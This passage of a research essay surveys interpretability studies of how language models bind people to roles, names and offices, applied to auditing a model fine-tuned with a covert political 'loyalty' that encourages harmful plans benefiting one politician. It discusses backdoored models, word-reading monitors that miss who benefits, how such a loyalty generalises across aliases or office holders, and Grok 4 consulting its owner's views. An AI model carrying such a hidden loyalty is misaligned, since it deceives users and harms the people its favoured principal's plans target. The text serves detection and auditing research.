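| The user will harm B | stays off | fires |

In the last row, nobody fills the beneficiary role, so its node never fires and never interrupts the signal. This makes sense in the original model, where a stored fact should also match the question "Did John give Mary something?" For a loyalty it would be a serious mistake, because the model would encourage anyone with a harmful plan who didn't say whom it would benefit. The detector must therefore also require "beneficiary" and A to fire together at some point in the cycle. Tests that only swap the roles or substitute other politicians would miss this error.

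A role detector can also respond to gains that the text never states. If a user plans to silence the only witness against A, a rule can make "beneficiary" fire in A's phase, just as "owner" fired in Mary's. The detector needs no separate entry for witnesses, contracts or elections, as long as the model infers who benefits. This would be a considerable advantage for a broad loyalty.

Checking roles doesn't prevent leakage between politicians with similar vectors, however. Shastri and Ajjanagadde's model avoids it by giving each person a separate node.

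A detector can also be too narrow. Shastri and Ajjanagadde's detector works whatever phase John has, because it checks only whether he and "giver" fire together. If John had always had the same phase during training, a learned detector could have relied on that phase instead, and it would fail when his phase changed. A language model's detector could similarly rely on where A usually appears in the conversation, or on how the training conversations introduce him. That may be one reason Lamerton and Roger's diluted models hardly ever showed their loyalty when Petri wrote the conversations.

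## How language models bind entities within a text

In Shastri and Ajjanagadde's network, things that belong together fire at the same moment. Many language models seem to mark pairs in a similar way, using vectors instead of timing. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found this with a simple task in which a short text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model has to name the city where Bob lives. To answer "Bangkok", it must keep track of which person goes with which country.

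### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model labels each pair with a *binding identifier*, which consists of two vectors. The model adds one of them to the person's vector and the other to the country's:

- vector for the person = name + b(k)
- vector for the country = country + c(k)

Here k is 1 for the first pair in the text and 2 for the second. When the question mentions Bob, whose vector contains b(2), the model looks for the country whose vector contains c(2). The identifier holds no information about Bob or Thailand. If Bob had come first in the text, his vector would contain b(1) instead.

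Feng and Steinhardt tested this in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. They estimated the difference between the identifiers of the first and second pairs by averaging over 500 samples with different names and countries. They then added this difference to one country's vector and subtracted it from the other's, which swaps the identifiers without changing the countries. They did the same with the people. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that the text supports.

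| Identifiers exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing. The two edits cancelled out when made together, because each person's identifier again matched that of the right country. If the edits merely damaged the model, making both should have been worse than making one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

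The identifiers also work across tasks. In texts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the identifiers with ones from other tasks. Identifiers from a task about fruits gave 80% accuracy and those from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, compared with 88% for the original task's own identifiers and 33% for guessing. Every sufficiently large model they tried used identifiers, and the edits worked better in larger models. In one question-answering task, however, the model bound entities by some other method.

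Identifiers are arbitrary, and no fixed identifier means "A" or "gains". A loyalty triggered when A gains therefore has to depend on whether A's identifier matches the gain's, rather than on the presence of one particular identifier vector. If the training conversations always introduced A first, the behaviour could come to depend on the first identifier instead, and it might then also fire for anyone else who is introduced first.

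### Three ways to find the answer

Lists of two or three pairs are an easy case. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied longer lists in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on ten tasks.

Researchers had mostly concluded that models retrieve bound items by position. Asked what Ann loves, the model would work out that Ann is in the second pair, say, and then fetch the food from the second pair. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspected that models had other methods too, and designed pairs of texts in which each method would give a different answer:

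| Position in the list | Text the model has to answer from | Text that supplies the vector |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

The question about the left-hand text is what Tim loves, so the correct answer is tea. The question about the right-hand text is what Ann loves. The researchers ran the model on the right-hand text, took its vector from the end of the question, and copied it into the run on the left-hand text. The new answer reveals what the vector contained:

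- If it contained a position, the model says "jam", the second item in the left-hand list. This is the *positional* mechanism.
- If it contained the name in the question, the model says "ale", which Ann loves in the left-hand text. This is the *lexical* mechanism.
- If it contained a pointer to the answer itself, the model says "pie". This is the *reflexive* mechanism.

The model used positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the remaining errors there were items close to the right position, so the model tracked position only approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were much more precise and compensated for this.

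These models need a pointer to the answer because they read only from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "tea" can include information about Tim, but the vector for "Tim" can't include anything about tea. If the question is who loves tea, the model can't search for a name labelled "tea", so an earlier step has to produce a pointer to Tim.

"Pie" could also mean that the copied vector already contained the answer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the experiment with an answer, "cod", that didn't occur in the left-hand text. The model did not output "cod", which is consistent with the vector holding a pointer that now had nothing to point to. When they copied the vector from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, the model did output "cod".

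A formula that combined the three mechanisms predicted the probabilities a small Gemma model gave to its possible answers, with a similarity of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming every answer was equally likely.

In a long conversation that mentions many people, a loyalty that relied on the positional mechanism might credit A with a gain that belongs to someone mentioned nearby. Greater distance between the items makes this worse. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the items, up to about 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became very imprecise for most of the first half of the list.

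Because a model reads from left to right, word order also affects where it can store A's role. In "The user will harm B to help A", the word "help" comes before A, so A's own vector can record that A benefits. In "A will benefit if the user harms B", the model computes A's vector before it reads "benefit", so a later word's vector has to store the connection. Fine-tuning mainly on one type of sentence might therefore train the model to retrieve A's role from a position that doesn't contain it in the other type.

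### Relations and changes

An identifier links Bob to Thailand but doesn't record how they are connected. This is enough when each person has only one country, but not when Bob was born in one country and works in another, or when a plan brings A money and makes him lose his seat.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, therefore used texts that state several facts about each person, such as where Sean and Jose come from and where they live now. They numbered the people and the relations in order of appearance. If Jose comes second and "lives in" is the second relation, Jose's current city, Berlin, has the index pair (2, 2). They then searched the vectors of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B for directions that predict these two numbers.

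Two to five directions were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly. When plotted along the two main directions, the vectors form a rough grid, with people along one side and relations along the other. Dai and colleagues call each position in the grid a cell.

The models also use the grid to answer questions. Dai and colleagues asked where Jose lives while moving the vector for "Berlin" around the grid. They posed the question indirectly, giving Sean and his city as an example, so that the model couldn't just look for matching words. "Berlin" was the likeliest answer when its vector was in the cell for Jose's current city, and became less likely as the vector moved away. Shifting the person or relation index in the question changed the answer accordingly.

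The grid reflects meaning as well as numbering. Relations with similar meanings had similar positions, so "works as" was close to "serves as" and further from "hates being". This matters for the overlap between role vectors, which would make a reader tuned to "A gains" respond partly to "A is harmed". If the pattern holds for plans, "gains" and "is harmed" may be fairly easy to separate, because their meanings are opposed. "Gains" and "avoids a loss" would be close together, which would suit a loyalty to A, since both are good for A. But Dai and colleagues tested facts such as jobs and cities, in texts written by a program or another language model. They didn't test cases where the same person is the subject of one fact and the object of another, as politicians often are.

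Facts can also change during a text. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, Oh and Demberg (2026) told a model that box R held a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. They then told it to swap the contents of R and S, and asked what R contained. The model might update its record of all the boxes as soon as it reads about the swap, or it might keep the original record and the swap separate and combine them only when a question requires it.

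Their experiments on two Gemma and two Llama models favour the second possibility. The models retrieved "sock" from the place where the text first mentioned it. Replacing the vector at the end of the sentence about the swap mostly affected answers about the box in question, whereas replacing the vector just before the answer had a stronger effect for all three boxes. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) also favours this possibility, as its probes of Llama 3.1 70B's vector at the final token found no consistent record of all the boxes' contents.

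Oh and Demberg then looked for the attention heads responsible. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 38 of 672 heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of the same size. Some of these heads redirect the search from R's original identifier to S's, and others fetch the object. In Gemma, the redirection depends on a match between what a head searches for and how earlier words are labelled, while in Llama it depends mostly on the labels.

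These results concern a single swap among a few boxes, but they raise a problem for a model fine-tuned to be loyal to A. Suppose a user describes a plan that would put A in office, and later mentions that A has withdrawn and B is now the candidate. The model may be able to work out that B benefits, but it may do so only when something in the conversation prompts it to, such as a question about who benefits. Whether deciding how to respond to the plan also prompts it depends on what the model learned in fine-tuning. If it doesn't, the model will encourage a plan that now helps B, because it still treats A as the candidate.

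### Reading facts from a model that gives wrong answers

A model can represent a text correctly and still give false answers about it. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) built probes that read whole facts, such as "Greg is a nurse", from the model's vectors without questioning it. They used Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, and texts that each give the country, occupation and favourite food of two people.

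A *propositional probe* first uses simple probes to detect which names, countries, occupations and foods the text mentions, and where. It then uses a measure of binding to match each country, occupation or food with the person whose vector contains the most similar identifier.

To build this measure, Feng and colleagues had to find the part of the vectors that holds the identifiers. They erased the difference between two pairs' identifiers, which reduced the model's answers to chance, and then calculated which changes to a person's vector and an attribute's vector would together restore the right answers. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions captured most of the effect. With other choices of 50 dimensions, the probes mostly failed to match people to attributes.

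Feng and colleagues compared each probe's list of facts with the true list, dividing the number of facts that appear in both by the number that appear in either. With six facts in each text, a probe that gets one wrong scores 0.71. For comparison, they also asked the model about each fact directly.

| Test | Asking the model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
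| Short stories, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations, after backdoor training | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The probes were trained only on simple English sentences, so their results on stories and in Spanish are impressive. Instructing the model to give opposite answers halved its score but did not change the probes' score.

For the last row, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly, a backdoor that an English-speaking user might never notice. Every answer was wrong after this training, but the probe still recovered most of the facts. It recovered all six in only 9% of the texts, compared with 26% before the training, so the training had either damaged the model's record of the text somewhat or made it harder for the probe to read.

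This shows that a behaviour can contradict what a model represents, but it doesn't show whether the backdoor used the bindings. The score of 0.00 is consistent with two ways of answering a question about Greg's job. A model could look up the right answer and avoid it, to be sure of being wrong, or it could name a job at random, which would nearly always be wrong because there were at least 14 possible answers of each type.

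The probes also couldn't distinguish a sentence about harming B to help A from one about harming A to help B. They identify a relation by the type of thing involved, so a country is always where someone lives and a food is always what someone likes. Type can't separate the beneficiary of a harmful plan from the victim, because both are people. Feng and colleagues leave the binding of roles to fillers to future work. Their measure also became unreliable when the text included three people.

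The binding itself may sometimes be wrong. In a test where the text made it clear that the CEO was a woman, the model's answers often followed the stereotype, and the probe's readings sometimes did too, though less often. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias affects both how the model binds and how it answers. Dai and colleagues later used their grid to read bindings for the same kind of text, and the readings were right 94% of the time when the facts went against the stereotype and 95% when they fitted it. They used newer models, so it's hard to say whether the bindings had improved or the method was better.

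A strong association might distort a loyal model's bindings in the same way. If A always gains in the training examples, the model could become slightly more likely to represent A as the beneficiary of any plan that mentions him. A behaviour that depends on this binding would then fire even when B is the one who gains.

### What fine-tuning changes

If a model already binds people to facts, fine-tuning could build on this ability or create a separate one. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama model with three fine-tuned versions, one trained on conversations and two on arithmetic. Each model read a list of seven boxes and their contents and had to say what was in one of them.

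Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads in the original model that could do this task as well as the whole model. Some heads find the right box's position in the list, others pass it on, and a final group uses it to fetch the object. Prakash and colleagues then kept only these 72 heads active in the fine-tuned versions.

| Model | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, original 72 heads only |
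|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 66% |
| Trained on conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Trained on arithmetic, small add-on weights | 82% | 73% |
| Trained on arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Guessing would give 14%, and random sets of heads scored about 0%. The original heads therefore accounted for most of the performance in every version, although they had not been selected for the fine-tuned models. The two arithmetic models had larger circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original ones, and the additional heads performed the same kinds of functions.

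Prakash and colleagues also copied the outputs of the fetching heads from the arithmetic models into the original model. This alone raised the original model's accuracy to the fine-tuned level. The original model could therefore use the fine-tuned heads' outputs, so fine-tuning hadn't replaced the way the model stores this information.

The result makes it unlikely that training a loyalty would build a new system for tracking who gains, since the loyal behaviour can presumably use the existing one. But arithmetic training improved a skill that the task required, while Lamerton and Roger's training mostly taught models when to stop refusing and did not require them to use their bindings better. Prakash and colleagues note that they studied only one task and three fine-tuned models.

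They also suggest that if developers make the original model safe, fine-tuning is much less likely to introduce dangerous behaviour. This doesn't follow from their experiments. A model that can recognise plans, politicians and beneficiaries already has every ability that a loyalty needs, and it may have acquired those abilities for harmless reasons. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds to what it can already recognise.

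### A bag of concepts

None of these experiments swapped the roles of two people in the same event. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) did so in *A Bag of Concepts?*, motivated by a practical question about monitoring.

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues described a small part of the residual stream that researchers can translate into words. For each word in the vocabulary, they found the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say it. The directions most active at a given moment form a list of concepts that the model may be using but has not mentioned. A monitor could check this list for signs of deception, but the list might be the same whether the model intends to trick its user or the user intends to trick the model.

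Dawlah and colleagues tested three models, Qwen3.6 27B and two versions of Gemma 3, on 2,400 sentences each. The sentences came in groups of four that varied who did what and who came first. After each sentence, they asked the model who had treated someone. One group gave these results:

| Sentence | Probability of answering "doctor" |
|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | 99% |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor | 100% |
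| The doctor was treated by the lawyer | 27% |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | 8% |

The model's top answer was right every time. Its confidence was lower when the lawyer was the one treating, perhaps because doctors usually treat people, and lowest when the doctor was also mentioned first. A researcher can average out the effect of word order by using all four versions.

Dawlah and colleagues then trained probes to predict which person had acted, using the vector at the end of the sentence. Random guessing would be right half the time.

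| Part of the residual stream | Qwen3.6 27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| All except the part readable as words | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| A random part of the same size as the readable one | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| The part readable as words | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The models clearly represent who did what to whom, but almost entirely outside the part that a word-reading monitor would cover. That part is slightly less informative about these roles than a random selection of directions, and more complicated probes didn't close the gap. Such a monitor could detect that a conversation involves A and harm, but not whether A is the victim or the beneficiary.

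The near-perfect scores come from probes tested on pairs of people that were also in the training data. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probes on doctors with nurses and teachers with students, and tested them on drivers with passengers, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to about 28%, well below chance. They attribute this to the experimental setup, which is plausible because the vector at that point covers both people and nothing specifies whether the probe should track the driver or the passenger. At the person's own position in the sentence, probes on the whole residual stream were right about 59–64% of the time with new pairs. This is better than chance, but it's weak evidence for a general representation of "the one who acts". An auditor who trains a probe to recognise that A gains at B's expense should therefore check that it still works when C replaces B.

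The causal experiments had mixed results. In the two Gemma models, pushing the vectors along a direction for a person's role changed whom the model named as the one who acted. But the answer changed in much the same way whatever the sentence had stated, and a direction for someone not in the sentence had a similar effect on the gap between the two roles. The push seems to have influenced the answer without changing the binding. The edits may also have been too weak, because the researchers tried to turn one profession into another as a separate check, and this failed in all three models.

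They also removed the ten most active word-like directions at the position of the person in question. In the larger Gemma model, accuracy on who acted fell from 99% to 74%, but the model could still recall which professions the sentence mentioned. Removing ten random directions did almost no damage. So the readable part contributes to binding in that model, even though a probe can't read the roles from it. In Qwen, removing it made little difference.

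Dawlah and colleagues count the smaller Gemma model as another negative result, but the evidence there is less clear. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 74%. They exclude this drop because the comparison task wasn't equally difficult to begin with, the model also got worse at that task, and removing random directions did some damage too. The larger Gemma model was the only one of the three trained to follow instructions, so its result could be due to that training, its size, or neither.

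### Whether a trained behaviour uses the binding

These models can usually tell who fills which role, and they use that information when asked about it, but a trained loyalty may not. The same residual stream also contains A's name, the user's tone, the word "harm" and the fact that A gains, and a trained behaviour can depend on any combination of these. Lamerton and Roger's positive-only model often encouraged users who wanted to act against A, though it could very probably have said whom they wanted to hurt.

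An attention head weights earlier words by comparing a query vector with each word's key vector. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) found small subspaces for binding in these vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. Their method can also calculate how much each feature contributes to the comparison. Applied to a loyal model, it could show whether the heads behind the behaviour attend to A because of his name or because of his link to the gain.

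Exchanging identifiers would be a more direct test. If a user describes a plan after which A wins an election and B goes to prison, a researcher could exchange the identifiers of A and B inside the model and check whether it still encourages the plan. This would serve the same purpose as the role edits that DISCOVER allows, but wouldn't require a full list of the roles in advance. The wording stays the same, so a warmer tone towards A can't explain a change in the model's response.

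Feng and Steinhardt kept the vectors for the rest of the text fixed during an exchange. In a long conversation, the vectors for later words may already contain a summary of who gains, so the model would instead need to process those words again after the edit. Otherwise the behaviour could continue because it relies on the old summary, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it ignores roles.

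## Whether training attaches to a name, a person or an office

Binding identifiers last for only one conversation, so a model with a loyalty stored in its weights has to identify the principal again each time. Users don't always use the name that appeared in training. They may write "the finance minister" or "the senator who wrote the housing bill", and a year later someone else may be finance minister.

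Suppose A is finance minister throughout the training examples, which always mention both his name and his office. At least three rules fit these examples. The behaviour could depend on the name as a string of letters, the person the name refers to, or the office, whoever holds it. The table assumes the model can work out who is meant.

| Who gains from the user's plan | Name rule | Person rule | Office rule |
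|---|---|---|---|
| A, named, while he is minister | encourages | encourages | encourages |
| A, described only as the author of the housing bill | refuses | encourages | encourages |
| A, named, after he has left office | encourages | encourages | refuses |
| A's successor as minister | refuses | refuses | encourages |
| A stranger who shares A's name | encourages | refuses | refuses |

The person and office rules both depend on facts that connect names, descriptions and offices. Models learn many such facts but can't always use them in both directions.

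### The reversal curse

A model that learns "A is B" in training often can't infer "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, on short statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. For some celebrities the name always came before the description, and for others always after. The table shows how often the largest model answered new questions correctly.

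| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Models trained with the name before the description assigned the right name no more probability than a random one when prompted with the description. Larger models did no better, and neither did models also trained on other celebrities' facts in both orders.

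GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real people. It could name a parent of 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but given those parents, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data. Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the problem lies in what training stores.

To identify A from "the senator who wrote the housing bill", a model has to go from description to name. For a famous politician, the pretraining data will include plenty of text that gives the description before the name. A little-known executive may be harder to identify from a description.

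In a further experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on instructions to give a certain answer to a certain question. When the question came first in the instruction, the models followed it more than 80% of the time. When the answer came first ("Answer with this when you see that"), they followed it less than 7% of the time, probably by chance. A model that has learned a written rule may therefore fail to act on it because the text put the behaviour before the condition.

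Reversal is easy to confuse with the exchange of roles in earlier sections. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a valid reversal needs the inverse relation, which swapping A and B may not give. "The user will harm B to help A" reverses to "A will gain from the user's harm to B", which describes the same plan, so a loyalty to A should still apply. Swapping A and B instead gives "The user will harm A to help B", a different plan to which that loyalty should not apply.

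### A binding problem in the weights

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the reversal curse to how transformers represent the same thing in different places. Their first experiment used an invented world in which each person was a single symbol with its own vector, instead of a name. Each of six relations had an inverse, as "wife" has "husband". They trained a standard transformer on both directions of the facts about one group of people, but only one direction of each fact about a second group, and then tested whether it could supply the missing directions.

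Wang and Sun showed that a transformer can learn to reverse facts well. They scored each answer as one divided by the correct answer's position in the model's ranking, so a correct first choice counts as 1 and a correct second choice as 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.81 to 0.975. These figures slightly overstate the models' performance, because they come from the checkpoint that did best on the test questions themselves.

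Wang and Sun then gave every person a first name and a surname, with ten people sharing each name. Accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0% regardless of model depth. They propose two causes for this drop.

One is *inconsistency*. When a model reads a name, its lower layers form a representation of the person. When it predicts a name, the representation forms in the upper layers. Ordinary training does not force the two to match, so what the model learns about Mary Stone when it reads her name may not help it produce her name as an answer.

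A loyalty trained on senator A's name could stay off when a prompt describes A only as the senator who wrote the housing bill, even if the model would answer "A" when asked who that was. The model has to recall A from the description, and the resulting vector may differ from the one that the name produces. If the loyalty is attached to the vector for the name, the description may not trigger it. Nobody seems to have tested this on a loyal model.

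The other proposed cause is *entanglement*. Let a and b be a network's vectors for two people, and let α and β be the activations of the hidden units that produce them. If a training step uses both people, the vector for the first changes by

change in a = −η (α · α) gₐ − η (α · β) g_b

where η is the size of the step, and gₐ and g_b are the gradients for the two people, which point in the directions that would increase the error. If α and β both have length 1 and α · β is 0.3, then a receives its own correction plus 30% of the correction meant for b. The two people's vectors stay separate during learning only if their activations don't overlap.

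Unlike the leakage between similar politicians in a tensor product, this interference happens while the network learns, and similar names alone can cause it. Lamerton and Roger tested politicians who resemble A, but this interference suggests also testing somebody who shares A's surname and whose politics are nothing like his.

### Repairs and what they store

To fix the inconsistency, Wang and Sun trained a network to predict the vector of the next concept instead of its name, a method that is a type of joint-embedding predictive architecture. Training moved each prediction closer to the vector the network forms when it reads the right person's name, and further from the vectors of other people.

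This broke the curse, but deeper networks did worse. A shallow version scored 0.864 on the measure above, and the deepest scored 0.230. Scores also fell as more people shared each name. Both results are consistent with entanglement, which should accumulate from layer to layer. Making the network wider helped slightly. Replacing part of it with a memory layer, in which each name activates only a few of a very large number of units, helped much more. Memory layers did not help a standard transformer that still predicted names, so both this change and the earlier one were necessary.

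The experiments support the binding explanation, but the repairs were tailored to the experiments. The researchers had to know where in the network the concepts formed, and their memory layer relied on every name belonging to exactly one person. They warn that the layer would impede learning where several names refer to the same thing. That applies to a politician who is also known by a nickname and an office.

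A simpler remedy suggests that the curse isn't built into transformers. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. Although these statements contain no information about whom Alice married, adding them raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reversed facts from almost zero to 50%. The researchers also proved that the method works for a simplified one-layer transformer.

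A repaired model may still store a fact and its reverse separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide words and make the model fill them in. One such method brought Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to 45% on reversed questions about the invented celebrities, where ordinary training left it near zero. But the internal vectors for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and a simple probe couldn't tell such a pair from two unrelated facts. The model seemed to have stored two entries, though they may be linked in a more complicated way, since the probe could detect only linear links.

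Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that reversal failed completely if the model never had to predict, during training, the person it later had to name. Developers often fine-tune chat models only on the assistant's replies. If those replies don't mention A, the model never has to predict his name, and the fine-tuning probably does little to connect new descriptions to him. The loyalty then depends on whatever connections the model formed in pretraining.

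### One person under several names

Language models connect different names for the same person or thing, but inconsistently. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same factual questions under different names for the same person or thing, taken from Wikipedia's redirect pages. One model, Pythia-12B, correctly said that David Guetta is a DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also got a Spanish footballer's sport wrong under his full name but right under the name "Pepillo II".

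All 13 models changed some of their answers in this way. Differences in spelling and punctuation did little harm, aliases and abbreviations did more, and initials such as "NYT" were especially hard. Knowledge does pass between names, though unreliably. How often a person appeared in the training data under *any* name helped to predict accuracy, even after accounting for how common the particular name was.

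How the training text refers to a person may also matter. *LMEnt* (2025) distinguished passages that name people from those that use a pronoun or a phrase like "the 47th president", and its results suggest that the form of reference affects which facts a model learns.

For a loyalty, this predicts something between the name rule and the person rule. The behaviour should carry over well to misspellings of A's name and less well to his nickname. An auditor who tests one alias and sees no effect can't conclude much, because the model might still respond to another alias, perhaps even more strongly than to the full name.

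### Behaviours tied to named assistants

Factual questions are only a stand-in for behaviour. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper that shares many authors with *The Reversal Curse*, tied behaviours to names directly. The researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. One, Pangolin, was described as answering in German, but the training data contained no examples of it doing so. The researchers then asked the model to answer as Pangolin and checked the language of the reply.

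The models failed to behave as described when they were fine-tuned on a single description of each chatbot, repeated many times. When they were fine-tuned on 300 paraphrases of each description, the largest GPT-3 model behaved as described in 17% of tests, compared with about 2% before fine-tuning.

In a harder version, the prompt didn't mention Pangolin. It referred to "Latent's AI assistant", and separate training documents explained that a company called Latent had released Pangolin. No document connected the company to German. The best model, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, scored only 9%, but with one of the prompts GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, which they could only do by linking Latent to Pangolin and Pangolin to German. A model can therefore apply behaviour tied to a name when the prompt gives only a description, though these old models seldom did. Current models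 are far stronger, and scores in the original experiments rose with model size.

A behaviour tied to one name can also spread to other names once it is rewarded. In a final experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text about Pangolin received a reward for writing positive film reviews and one ten times as large for writing in German. It quickly learned to earn the larger reward, and after 500 steps 88% of its answers were in German. A control model trained without the Pangolin text never learned to do this. Afterwards, however, the first model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

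As with Lamerton and Roger's positive-only model, nothing in the training discouraged the behaviour under other names.

Training on several personas at once supplies the missing contrast, because each persona's examples effectively serve as negative examples for the others. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to follow one policy as the default assistant and different policies for other personas. When asked, the models could describe how each persona behaves and largely kept them apart. However, keeping trained names apart is easier than recognising one of them under a new description.

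### Presidents called up by number

A behaviour that follows an office needs a rule with a placeholder for whoever holds the office. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) contains the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can produce such a rule.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on prompts containing eight-digit codes. Part of each code was the number of a US president, and the other digits were noise. The model learned to answer in the character of that president. The training data left out Barack Obama and Donald Trump, along with their codes. In some training runs, the model still answered as Obama or Trump when given the missing code. In other runs, which differed only in their random seed, it did not.

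A model that had memorised a list of codes would have nothing to retrieve for a code that isn't on the list. The successful models must have learned something closer to

behaviour = answer as president number n

where n comes from the code and the name comes from what the model already knew about American history. Fine-tuning supplied the rule, and pretraining supplied the value. One correct answer would be weak evidence, since a model that had merely noticed who was missing could guess right half the time. Each of the two codes has to call up the right man.

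The difference between runs matters as much as the success. From the same examples, one model learned a general rule and another apparently learned a list, so nobody could have predicted from the training data alone which one a model would learn.

A loyalty to an office would be harder to learn in this way. The presidents' codes changed with the president from example to example, which gave the model evidence that n was a variable. If A is finance minister in every example of a loyalty, nothing in the data indicates that someone else could hold the office. The order of the presidents is also very well documented, whereas few models will have learned who runs procurement at a mid-sized ministry.

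### When someone else takes the office

Even a model that has learned the office rule can serve the wrong person if its information about who holds the office is out of date. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 changes of office between 2010 and 2024, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and looked for cases where a model could give the new holder's name but still preferred the old one.

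The model gave an earlier holder's name in 4–10% of the cases where it knew the new holder, and in up to 23.5% for heads of state. Putting a date before the question recovered the newer name in 61–81% of these conflicts. Activation patching with a single vector from a dated run also switched the answer 72–85% of the time at the best layer.

A loyalty tied to "the president" could favour the former president in one conversation and the current one in the next because the second user mentioned the year. This would look to an auditor like loyalty to two people, or like leakage between similar politicians. The four models are small and none had been trained to follow instructions, so the rates may differ in deployed systems.

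Access to the internet doesn't remove the problem. In October 2026, *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight leading models that could search the web. Some requests asked directly whether a person still held an office, while others depended on it without saying so. One of these indirect requests asked for leaders of European capitals who could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. Anne Hidalgo would have been an obvious suggestion until she left office as mayor of Paris in March 2026.

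When the models used their own search tools, their accuracy was typically 15 points lower on the indirect requests than on the direct ones, even when they were set to reason at length. At a low reasoning setting, the gap was 18.7 points. In a version where Phukan and colleagues could follow every search, about half of the failures occurred because the model never checked whether the person was still in office.

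To tell loyalty to A from loyalty to his office, a tester can wait until the office changes hands, or describe such a change in the prompt, and ask the model separately who holds the office now. If the model names the successor but still favours A, it may be loyal to A himself. It may also be loyal to the office but have failed to recall who holds it when responding to the user's plan. Stating that the successor has taken over, just before the user describes the plan, helps distinguish these explanations.

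The distinction also matters to whoever installs the loyalty. If an executive trains a model to serve "the head of the company", it will serve the rival who ousts him, whereas a model trained to serve him by name may remain loyal after he has lost any right to give it orders.

### Grok 4 and its owner's views

Within days of Grok 4's release on 9 July 2025, users noticed that it tended to look up Elon Musk's opinions. This shows that a deployed model can come to favour one person's views with no known training to do so.

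Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt. He asked whom the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word. Its visible reasoning included the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It searched X, Musk's social network, for his posts on the subject and answered "Israel". According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the model also searched for Musk's views when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked a neutral question about mangoes.

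Grok readily disclosed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The prompt told Grok to consult sources representing all sides and did not mention Musk. Willison guessed instead that Grok turned to Musk when asked for its opinion because it had information that it was Grok, that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI.

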